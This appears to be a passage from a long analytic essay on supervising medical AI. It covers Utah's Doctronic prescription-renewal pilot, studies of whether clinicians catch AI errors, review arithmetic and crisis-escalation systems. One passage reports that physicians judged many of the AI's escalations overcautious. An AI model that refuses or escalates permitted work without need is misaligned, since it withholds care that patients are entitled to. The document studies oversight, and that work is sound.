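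The 13 flags are hard to interpret without knowing how many renewals the volunteers had read. If they had read all of the nearly 600, the rate would be a little over 2%, but if they had read 200, it would be 6.5%. A flag doesn't mean that a patient was harmed, and Doctronic says there have been no adverse events, though it has no sure way of learning about one. A patient who starts bleeding goes to a hospital, which may not know which service renewed the prescription.

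The pilot was still in prior review when Fierce Healthcare described it, seven months after it began. It can't have progressed very far since under the current rule, because with fewer than 600 completed renewals, at most two groups of medicines could have reached 250 renewals each, and only if patients had asked for little else. The original 12-month term ended in October 2026. Extensions are not automatic, and the state does not appear to have announced whether it granted one. On 19 November, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as open to patients.

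### What a set number of reviewed cases can prove

Suppose Doctronic's physicians had reviewed 250 renewals and found no serious errors. The true rate of serious errors could still be well above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent cases contain no serious errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out a rate if this chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*, known as the rule of three.

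For 250 cases, the limit is 3/250, or 1.2%. For all 1,250 cases in the first two stages, it is 0.24%. These are the highest rates that are plausible given the evidence, and the true rate may be much lower. But if a service renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year, a rate of 0.24% would mean 240 serious errors.

The table also shows the calculation from the other direction, for a system that makes one serious error in every 1,000 renewals.

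| Renewals reviewed | Highest plausible rate if reviewers find no serious error | Chance of finding at least one if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 22% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 39% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 71% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

A system with that error rate would therefore have a 78% chance of getting through prior review of 250 cases without a serious error. This stage can expose a bad system but can't distinguish a good one from a very good one, which may be the distinction that matters when a drug can kill.

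Monthly sampling can be slow to detect serious errors. Suppose a service grows to 5,000 renewals a month and physicians read 10% of them. At one serious error per 1,000 renewals, about five patients a month would receive a dangerous renewal, but the 500 sampled cases would include at least one of these errors in only 39% of months. Physicians would find the first after about two and a half months on average, when about a dozen patients would already have received a dangerous renewal. Doctronic's actual volume was fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, or about 67 a month, so a 10% sample would be about seven cases. Reading 3,000 cases at this pace would take more than 35 years.

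All these figures are optimistic because they depend on the physician noticing every error in the cases she reads. They also depend on the system staying the same. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals now that physicians have called many escalations overcautious. That might be an improvement, but it would affect the borderline cases, which physicians would have reviewed under the old settings. A cautious regulator would therefore restart the count for those cases.

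Counting by group also makes it safer to assume that the reviewed cases resemble later ones. If 250 pooled renewals had included only ten for blood thinners, all of them sound, the serious error rate for blood thinners could still plausibly have been as high as 26%. With 250 sound renewals for blood thinners alone, that limit falls to 1.2%.

The office says it demands more evidence where a wrong answer would do more harm. Its list of excluded drugs reflects this, but its review quota is 250 prescriptions for every drug group, including both vitamin supplements and anticoagulants. It would be more consistent to require perhaps 100 for the supplements and 3,000 for the anticoagulants, although at present volumes that would keep anticoagulants in prior review for many years. People who value quick access would object, with some reason, that this amounts to a prohibition.

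### The Medical Licensing Board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the licensing division, asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The letter's signatories, 11 of the board's 14 members, complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They also disputed that renewal is routine. They argued that each refill calls for a fresh judgement about the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who go without one may remain on outdated treatment for months or years.

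The Board's chair, the family physician Alan Smith, says in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that when he sees patients after six months, their medical history has often changed, and that a blood thinner becomes dangerous if the patient has developed an ulcer. The American College of Physicians made a similar case in a joint letter to him and opposed any renewal by AI without a physician's review at the time. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that members also learned at the Board's March meeting that a physician can't opt her own patients out, because Doctronic sells directly to consumers. A service she has never dealt with could continue a drug she was planning to stop.

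The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch and that a licensed physician was approving every renewal. There was therefore no unsupervised prescribing to suspend. The response also invited the Board to review the data and future proposals.

This is a fairly strong answer to the demand for immediate suspension. A physician who reads every case can stop a bad renewal, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious incidents after about three months. The company had rated the risk in its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at most. But the answer relies on physician review of every case, which the pilot is meant to remove, so it gives the Board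 no reason to accept the later stages that its members were worried about.

Supporters of the pilot see professional self-interest in doctors' opposition to it. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) presents the doctors as resisting affordable care. Doctors do earn money from appointments, but Doctronic earns money from renewals, so motives are weak evidence for either side. It would be more useful to compare AI renewals with the renewals patients get now, including those that an overworked clinician approves in a few seconds. Utah's agreement does not require a comparison group, and the state admits that there is little national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals. The office also said on its status page that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had left most of those measurements for later stages.

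### Health records the system cannot see

The most detailed exchange concerns which patient records the AI system can access. Surescripts can show that a pharmacy dispensed lisinopril in June, but not a July blood test that revealed failing kidneys or an August note in which a specialist told the patient to stop taking it. Jaiswal and colleagues, writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, found nothing in the public documents to show that Doctronic's system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. In a passage that Nonalgorithmic quotes, they write that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see". This is a serious objection to the automatic escalation route, which depends on such rules.

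The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) responded to this kind of criticism in a memorandum of 6 May. It considered three options:

- Doctronic could renew only if it obtained the patient's health record or the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment.
- Doctronic would have to recommend one or the other, and record the reason if the patient declined.
- Nothing would change.

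The office chose the middle option, arguing mainly that other prescribing channels often lack the full record too. Emergency doctors prescribe without it, telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients they don't know, and Utah pharmacists are already allowed to give emergency refills based on the pharmacy's own file. The office argued that requiring the record only from Doctronic would hold AI to a higher standard than people. It also worried that the requirement would reduce access to care, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

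The office acknowledges the flaw in its own comparison. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a pharmacist may remember her. Past records also matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats.

Two of the office's other arguments are weaker than they look. The first is that the record would add little because the list of medicines excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the same memorandum proposes that patients on two listed blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban, should have current laboratory values on file before a renewal, and that patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone should have a recent blood test. It also mentions kidney tests as relevant to metformin, another drug on the list. The second is that a physician reviews every renewal in advance. This argument will no longer apply when prior review ends, and the question of records will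 then need a new answer.

The strict option might also restrict access less than the office feared. A patient with no doctor and no accessible record could still have used the service by accepting the free appointment, so only those who refused or couldn't manage one would have been shut out. The bigger drawback would be the demand on physicians' time, which the pilot is supposed to save.

In response to the criticism, the office proposed screening questions about bleeding for patients on blood thinners, along with a physician visit after about 90 days. It has also removed two medicines from the list, butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide.

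### Independent evaluation and scope creep

Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, takes a middle position. Her *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) presents the pilot as a response to real problems of cost and access, with meaningful safeguards. But she found little information about how well the system performs and no plan for an independent evaluation once it was in use, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. She also worries that patients who no longer visit a doctor for renewals will miss preventive care. Researchers in law and ethics, whose article is covered in the Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*, similarly accept that AI renewals could help people take their medicines, but only in carefully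 defined settings.

The state has since moved towards Mello's position on evaluation. It began its own review of Doctronic's results, although it is using ten volunteers, a weaker check than an auditor would provide. New proposals must now go through outside evaluators. In October 2026 the state approved a third renewal service, August AI, which covers about 148 medicines and has better access to health records and clearer terms on liability, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) notes that August AI's system must also screen patients for suicidality.

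For its newest pilots, in which AI diagnoses and treats a few conditions, the office also describes a rule that a company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and that the report immediately returns the system to full physician review. Earned autonomy needs a rule like this, just as a trainee who makes a dangerous mistake goes back to close supervision the same day. Doctronic's agreement lacks this rule. It lets the state require new safeguards or end the pilot, but a serious error does not automatically bring back full review.

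Mello also worries about scope creep. She thinks most of the medicines on Doctronic's list are low risk, but Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* quotes her concern that approving one use of AI quickly leads to a much larger role than intended. Events in Utah partly support her concern. In January, state officials reassured the public that Doctronic's AI would not issue new prescriptions, but by October an app from another company, Nolla Health, was issuing them. The app examines a patient's face, grades the acne and prescribes one of eight creams or gels. A physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, the next 400 patients' weekly, and at least 10% each month after that, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

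An acne cream is much less dangerous than a blood thinner, so the new role may carry less risk than the old one. Nolla also met the Medical Licensing Board before receiving approval, and a physician the Board chose will oversee the reviews. But the approval was not based on Doctronic's record. The state allowed Nolla's system to start treatment before it had finished checking how well Doctronic's system continued treatment.

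## Can a clinician who reviews every case catch the AI's mistakes?

A clinician's approval protects patients only if she catches the AI's errors before signing. If clinicians usually do, a licensing board has good reason to hold them answerable for the AI decisions they approve, and the agreement rates in Utah's pilots are useful evidence of safety. But if they usually miss the errors, a clinician who approves every case may still be a liability sink, because her control is mostly nominal. Developers and care organisations would then have to prevent the errors themselves, and a high agreement rate might partly reflect doctors accepting whatever the system proposed.

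Automation bias can lead a clinician to follow a wrong recommendation, or to fail to act because the system raised no concern. A psychiatrist would make the second mistake if she felt reassured on reading that the man in the missed-warning case was "more organised".

Doctors can miss errors for reasons other than automation bias. A doctor who doesn't know that two drugs interact will miss the interaction with or without an AI system. To measure the bias, an experiment has to compare doctors who had AI advice with doctors who had none, and some of the most cited experiments don't.

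### Google's study of physician oversight

Google's g-AMIE, which interviews a patient and leaves all individual advice to a physician, is the most thoroughly studied example of prior review. It consists of several programs built on the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash. The program that conducts the interview collects the history, drafts a list of possible diagnoses, and asks questions to distinguish between them. It then summarises what the patient has written and asks for corrections.

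Another program checks every reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to that patient, the program rewrites it, making up to three attempts. When an actor playing a patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry but declined to discuss specific possibilities. After the interview, another program writes a medical note and a draft message to the patient.

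The overseeing physician sees all of this on one screen, with the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The note covers what the patient reported, any measurements or test results, the likely diagnoses and the plan. She can edit both the note and the message before deciding whether to send the message.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* compares g-AMIE with two groups of clinicians who did the same restricted job, one of 20 primary care physicians with about five years' experience or less and one of ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants. Actors played patients in 60 invented scenarios, each repeated with g-AMIE and both groups. Twenty other physicians with more experience then reviewed the notes without knowing who had done the interview. The researchers asked them to work as if they were responsible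 for the patient. Another 19 physicians then rated the results.

| Result | g-AMIE | Primary care physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first, as judged by an AI rater | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Draft message accepted, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Scenarios in which the reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 7% | 20% | 17% |
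| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68% | 35% | 43% |

g-AMIE did better than the clinicians on most measures, but the effect of the edits matters more here. Reviewers' changes to g-AMIE's notes improved the diagnoses in four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. The reviewers believed they had good reasons for their edits, and said that about 40% of the sections they read needed a clinically significant change. Yet the independent raters thought that in 26 of the 60 scenarios the reviewer had not edited g-AMIE's message appropriately.

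The reviewing physicians consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up or recalled incorrectly, and their edits improved the follow-up plans. But they tended to worsen g-AMIE's choice of tests, which was good without their edits.

The harmful edits have several possible explanations. Good notes have more room to get worse than to get better, so we would expect some decline after editing. The reviewers also had no training in the task and could not just send the patient a question. Some told interviewers that they wanted more ways to escalate a case. Reviewers and raters may also have disagreed about what makes a good note. For example, a doctor might cut the reasoning behind a diagnosis to save the next reader time, and lose marks for it.

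Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation, although the consultation times came from an earlier study. Reviewing g-AMIE's notes took slightly longer than reviewing a human's, because g-AMIE's were longer. Reviewers also found the work mentally demanding, which matters for a physician who has to do it all day.

The clinicians in the comparison groups were doing an unfamiliar job designed around an AI system, so the study is poor evidence that g-AMIE outperforms clinicians doing their usual work. Google also funded the study and employed its authors. The finding about edits is more credible, partly because it is awkward for a company proposing physician oversight as a safeguard. But the researchers did not plant dangerous errors, so the study can't show how many a reviewer would have stopped.

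### AMIE with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a related version of AMIE with real patients at a Boston primary care practice. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients about possible diagnoses, presenting them as points to discuss with their doctor. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient was at risk or very distressed, if the conversation could cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked.

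The supervising physicians did not have to stop any of the 100 conversations with AMIE. They identified one hallucination and clarified a clinical point in five cases, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*. In one case, the physician corrected AMIE for saying that a patient's past operation was still to come. By the rule of three, the true rate of conversations that need to be stopped could still plausibly be as high as 3%.

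Researchers could check AMIE's diagnoses for the 98 patients who also kept their appointments. Eight weeks later, three doctors used each patient's records to establish a final diagnosis. AMIE had ranked it first in 56% of cases and included it among its first seven suggestions in 90%. Physicians who did not know who had written each plan rated AMIE's and the doctors' plans about equally safe and appropriate, but considered the doctors' plans more practical and cheaper. This fits the finding that reviewers improved g-AMIE's follow-up plans. A doctor who knows the clinic and the patient may add more to the plan than to the diagnosis.

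The study shows less about whether doctors catch mistakes, because a physician who watches one conversation at a time, with nothing else to do, is a far more attentive supervisor than most clinics could afford. The doctors who later saw the patients received AMIE's transcript and summary, but 16 of the 60 who answered a survey about it had not had a chance to read them. They didn't have to approve anything, so this isn't the rate at which doctors would sign unread notes, but it does show how easily a busy clinic can skip a step that depends on reading. Libnanews' *AMIE* (2026) describes one doctor's concern that a mention of lymphoma had made a patient anxious, a harm that later review can't undo.

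Brodeur and colleagues excluded mental health complaints because nobody had validated AMIE for them. They also switched AMIE to a smaller, faster model after 50 conversations because replies were slow, so even in this small study, the supervisors oversaw two versions of the system.

In *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced a larger trial in which Google and the telehealth company Included Health would compare AI-supported care with standard practice among patients across the United States. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes the trial as ongoing.

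### Experiments with planted errors

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment in which Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-written replies to patients' messages to test whether doctors would notice them. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area each read 18 patient messages with draft replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission.

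On average, the 20 physicians missed two-thirds of the four flawed AI drafts. Each flawed draft got past at least 13 physicians, and only one physician dealt with all four. Yet 90% of the physicians found the AI drafts trustworthy, and 75% thought they were safe to use.

Four errors are too few to show which kinds doctors tend to miss, and doctors may take less care with an invented patient than with their own. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts were flawed. In a real inbox with one flawed draft in a hundred, a doctor would probably be less alert after reading dozens of good drafts in a row.

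Doctors do change AI drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots seldom used the drafts, and that nearly all the drafts needed editing. But a doctor who shortens a reply and makes it friendlier may still leave the wrong dose in it. A clinic that counts edits as evidence of careful review could therefore be badly misled.

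Training does not seem to solve the problem. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

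Doctors who received recommendations without planted errors scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The doctors given flawed recommendations also chose the right diagnosis less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%. The effect on doctors who followed the bad advice was probably larger than these averages, because the advice was sound in three of the six cases and, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

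These figures don't show what share of the AI's errors the doctors missed, and the trial had no group without AI. Doctors in the flawed group received bad advice instead of good advice on three cases, so some of the 14 points may reflect the loss of good advice rather than the effect of bad advice. The result still matters for supervised digital care, where a clinician who gets a wrong recommendation doesn't get the correct one either.

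Doctors did better in a larger study by Xu and colleagues, which tested nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, with an AI tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the physicians' accuracy held steady even when the tool gave a wrong answer with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong answers more than experienced doctors did. Wrong answers with explanations lowered laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, which is another reason not to rely on patients to catch medical errors.

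The experiments' results may differ partly because the tasks do. A doctor looking at a photograph of a rash can see the evidence and form her own opinion in seconds, but a doctor checking a reply about a patient's medicines has to look up what the reply leaves out. Much of supervised digital care is closer to checking a reply, and the most dangerous errors can be omissions, as in the missed-warning case.

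### What helps reviewers notice errors

Explaining the AI's reasoning, a popular remedy, has done little in experiments. In a study of medical images by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who saw predictions from a systematically biased AI model were right 61.7% of the time without explanations and 63.9% with them. The difference was not statistically significant, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. An explanation helps only if the clinician can see what is wrong with it, and a fluent one may make a wrong answer more persuasive.

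Asking clinicians to decide before they see the AI's answer looks more promising. Columbia DBMI reports that in the skin study, even physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first. Prior review normally follows this order, since the physician opens a case that already contains a proposed decision. A clinic could hide the proposal until the physician had recorded her own decision, but she would then be doing much of the work the system was supposed to save.

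Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, found no disadvantage in letting AI go first. They gave 70 US doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored about as well overall as those who answered first, and 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI was usually right, averaging 87% when it worked alone, so deferring to it usually helped. Deference does the most harm when the AI is wrong, and that harm is hard to measure in a trial with few wrong answers.

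Another approach is to tell the reviewer which answers to doubt. In a second trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in AI worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on medical tests and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

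The trial can't show which of the two cues helped, but the traffic light is more likely because it was specific to the case. It also changes human review, because other AI models found the suspicious answers and the doctor decided what to do about them. This works only if those models don't miss the same things as the first one. If all three had interpreted the man's message about giving his things away as tidying up, the psychiatrist would have seen a green light.

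### When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer

The experiments with planted errors create cases in which the AI is wrong and a good doctor could recognize the mistake. As AI improves, such cases become rarer, and reviewers may more often disagree with correct AI output.

In October 2026, Microsoft AI published *Building Medical Superintelligence*, which compares its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both started with a short description of a simulated patient, then asked questions and ordered tests. The physicians could use reference materials. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83.2% of the time and the physicians 36.1%, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

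The comparison was somewhat unfair to medicine because, as UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out, the physicians in the study worked alone, while specialists or teams usually handle such hard cases. The emergency cases came from hospital records, and Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) notes that when a record did not contain the answer to a question, the simulation could make one up. Clinicians who checked 71 of the records corrected the official diagnosis in 13 of them, so the answer key was imperfect. The study measured correct diagnoses, not whether patients recovered.

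Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss, and most of it would remain without Microsoft's system. UA.News reports that the language model GPT-5 reached 78.9% on the hard cases with a short prompt. A developer could build much of this ability into an ordinary clinic's programme.

Suppose a physician who is right in 46.8% of emergency cases reviews a system that is right in 80.3%, and that their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 cases, there would be about 92 in which she was right and the system was wrong, and about 427 in which the system was right and she was wrong. If she always insisted on her own answer, she would lose far more correct diagnoses than she gained. To help, she would need to recognise when she was right and the system was wrong.

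A clinician who reviews every case might catch the AI's mistakes, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease can still notice that the patient lacks its main symptom. But Everett and colleagues' results give little sign that doctors improve on a strong system. Doctors working with the AI averaged 82% to 85%, slightly below the 87% it reached alone, although the difference was not statistically significant. In an earlier trial with the same cases, doctors using an ordinary chatbot did significantly worse than the chatbot alone.

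Experienced doctors were better than Google DeepMind's "AI co-clinician" at identifying critical warning signs and guiding physical examinations in the company's simulation of 120 video consultations, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*. A reviewer who concentrated on warning signs might therefore help even if she was worse than the AI at diagnosis.

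### The arithmetic of review

In an invented example, a clinician reviews all 1,000 decisions made by an AI system, 20 of which are wrong. She corrects half of the errors, which is better than the physicians did in Biro and colleagues' experiment, but she also wrongly overrides 1% of the 980 correct decisions. She has removed ten errors and added about ten, so about 20 remain.

More generally, let *e* be the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overrides. The share of wrong decisions after review is

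*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Review reduces the number of errors only if it corrects more than it adds:

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*w*, or equivalently *c*/*w* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, the right-hand side is 49, so the reviewer must be at least 49 times as likely to correct a wrong decision as to spoil a correct one. The table shows what happens as the AI improves while the reviewer still corrects half of all errors and spoils 1% of correct decisions.

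| AI errors in 1,000 decisions | Corrected by the reviewer | Added by the reviewer | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 8 | 108 |
| 100 | 50 | 9 | 59 |
| 50 | 25 | 9.5 | 34.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 9.95 | 12.45 |

The same reviewer is very useful when the AI is poor and does harm when it is very good. This may partly explain why edits improved the clinicians' notes more often than g-AMIE's. The planted-error experiments mainly measured *c*, so we can't tell from them whether review helps overall. If the AI is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases and a reviewer corrects only a third of those errors, as Biro and colleagues' physicians did on average, review helps overall only if she spoils fewer than seven of the 980 correct decisions.

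Some errors do more harm than others, so counting them isn't enough. If the ten errors she corrects are dangerous drug interactions and the ten she adds are unnecessary appointments, review is clearly worth having. Similarly, in a chat programme for suicidal patients, an unnecessary call from a clinician does much less harm than a missed warning. Once harm is included, the condition becomes *ecH* > (1 − *e*)*wh*, where *H* is the average harm of an error she corrects and *h* the average harm of one she adds. Review can therefore be justified even when the AI is more accurate than the clinician, if her mistakes are mostly cautious ones.

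A clinic can also improve the ratio of errors corrected to errors added by showing the clinician where errors are likely. Suppose a warning light marks 100 of the 1,000 decisions, and those 100 include 15 of the 20 errors. If the clinician reads everything but changes only marked decisions, she corrects 7.5 errors and adds 0.85 on average. About 13 errors remain, including the five in unmarked decisions.

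The calculation supports those who want to reduce review as a system improves, but only if they know how good the system is. A clinic that believes its AI makes five errors in 1,000 decisions when it makes 50 would remove a reviewer who was preventing about 15 errors. The calculation also supports the demand that developers and care organisations share responsibility, because they control the quality of the AI, the warning light and how much time the reviewer has, while the clinician controls only how carefully she works within those limits.

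### When the AI checks the clinician

If a reviewer helps most when the first decision is often wrong, it may make sense to reverse the roles. The clinician would see the patient and decide, and the AI would look for mistakes.

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI to try a tool called AI Consult, which runs in the background while a clinician fills in the patient's record. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a possible concern and red for a serious one. The clinician has to look at a red warning before continuing but still makes the decision.

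*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares clinicians with and without AI Consult across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. In a sample of visits rated by independent physicians, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. They used it well only after Penda had actively encouraged them to.

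This is stronger evidence than most laboratory experiments provide, because the patients were real and the clinicians were doing their normal work. But the raters judged the visits from the records, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller records may make care look better than it was. OpenAI, which supplied the model, also helped run the study. The study did not establish that patients' health improved, although fewer errors should lead to that.

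In a trial by Everett and colleagues (2026), one group of 43 doctors answered each case using ordinary resources, then revised their answers after seeing an AI's analysis. Their average score rose from 75% to 82%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, scores rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in most of the others. The AI's second opinion helped about four times as often as it harmed, which is useful when doctors start at 75% and leave plenty to correct. The same kind of review would make decisions worse if 98% of them were already correct, because there would be few errors left to fix.

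The AI's review was not fully independent of the doctor's. Everett and colleagues compared the doctors' initial diagnoses with the AI's in a sample of 58 cases. All three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis in 48% of cases when the AI received the doctor's answer first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A system that repeats the doctor's suggestions will be worst at catching the mistakes the doctor is confident about. A clinic could reduce the problem by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer.

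Reversing the roles also makes responsibility easier to assign. The clinician has met the patient and formed her own opinion, so it is reasonable to ask her why she ignored a red warning. The developer is still responsible for warnings its tool fails to give. This arrangement can make a consultation in Nairobi safer, but it needs a clinician for every patient. It therefore can't provide a reply to a man who writes to his clinic late at night, and it does much less than g-AMIE or an AI renewal service to relieve a shortage of doctors.

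### A trial that could settle the question

None of these studies compares outcomes for real patients when a clinician reviews every AI decision with outcomes when nobody does. A trial could test this by randomly assigning patients to three groups. In the first, the AI's decisions would take effect without review, except that emergencies would be escalated automatically. In the second, a clinician would approve each decision before it took effect. The third would receive ordinary care from a clinician. The trial could also add a fourth group, treated by a clinician whose work an AI system checks.

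It would be better to start the trial with renewals of low-risk medicines, and wrong to start with suicidal patients. An independent committee should be able to stop the trial. Reviewers should have the same workload as in practice, and the trial should last long enough for them to get used to a system that is nearly always right, because a doctor's attention in the first week doesn't reliably predict her attention six months later.

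The researchers should save each AI decision before a clinician reviews it. Physicians could then use the patient's later records, as Brodeur and colleagues did, to compare it with the final decision without knowing which was which. This would measure both the errors that reviewers corrected and the ones they added. The researchers could also mix invented cases containing planted errors into the same queue, to see how reviewers handle dangerous mistakes that are too rare to study otherwise. But only the comparison between groups of patients can show whether review improves health, because it would also include the harm caused by waiting for a clinician's approval.

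The trial by Google and Included Health compares AI-supported care with standard practice, according to Schaekermann and Chen. It could show whether AI-supported care is as good as standard practice, but the researchers would also need a group that receives AI-supported care without reviewers to learn what the reviewers contribute.

The size of trial needed to test clinician review depends on how often serious errors reach patients. If review reduced these errors from 20 in 1,000 patients to 10, the trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If it reduced them from two in 1,000 to one, each group would need about 23,500. A national renewal service could recruit that many patients, but a single psychiatric clinic could not.

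## Can a clinician who sees only flagged cases be reached in time?

A clinic that can't have someone read every conversation may rely on escalation alone. Whether this is safe depends largely on how long the patient can wait. A patient whose request is referred to a physician by Utah's prescription renewal system can usually wait a day if they have tablets left, but a suicidal patient may need somebody within the hour.

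Escalation has six steps: the system detects a sign of danger, the sign crosses a threshold, the system alerts somebody, and that person reads the alert, contacts the patient, and records what happened. In the missed-warning case, the process ended before anyone received an alert. Even if the programme had recognised the man's message, he could still have gone without help because the on-call clinician's phone was on silent. The table applies Madeira and colleagues' layered accountability to each step.

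| Step | What can fail | Who holds the duty | What should happen at night or if the step fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a sign | The programme misunderstands an indirect message | Developer | A second, different detector checks the same message |
| Cross the threshold | The message scores slightly too low | Developer and clinic together | Someone reads a sample of near misses the next morning |
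| Alert somebody | The alert goes to a psychiatrist who is asleep | Clinic, which sets the rota | The alert goes to whoever is on duty |
| Read the alert | The clinician is busy or expects another false alarm | On-call clinician, if the clinic has given her time | After a few minutes the alert goes to a deputy |
| Contact the patient | The patient doesn't answer | On-call clinician | She tries the patient's emergency contact, then the emergency services if the danger warrants it |
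| Record the outcome | Nobody writes down what happened | The clinician who closes the alert | The day team looks for alerts with no outcome |

### Detecting a sign and crossing the threshold

The telehealth company Cerebral has a working escalation system with unusually detailed published results. Its patients write to human staff rather than a chatbot, and software searches their messages for signs of a crisis. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes the system. The software first filters out every message that contains none of 275 words and phrases common in crisis messages, such as "hopelessness". A statistical model then estimates how likely each remaining message is to indicate suicidal or homicidal thoughts, domestic violence or self-injury.

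To set the threshold, the company asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many false alarms they would read to avoid missing one crisis. After discussion they settled on 20. If a missed crisis is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, an alert is worth sending when the probability *p* of a crisis satisfies 20*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/21 (about 4.8%). This calculation assumes the model's probabilities are accurate. The threshold that worked best on Cerebral's data was 1%.

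In October 2022, patients sent 102,471 messages. The software caught 97.5% of the known crises, and about two-thirds of its alerts were for real crises. Four of the 17 crises it missed contained none of the listed phrases; patients had written things like "tired of being alive". The true detection rate was probably lower than 97.5%, because the researchers counted a miss only if a member of staff noticed the message and reported it. A crisis message that no one recognised would have been counted as correctly ignored.

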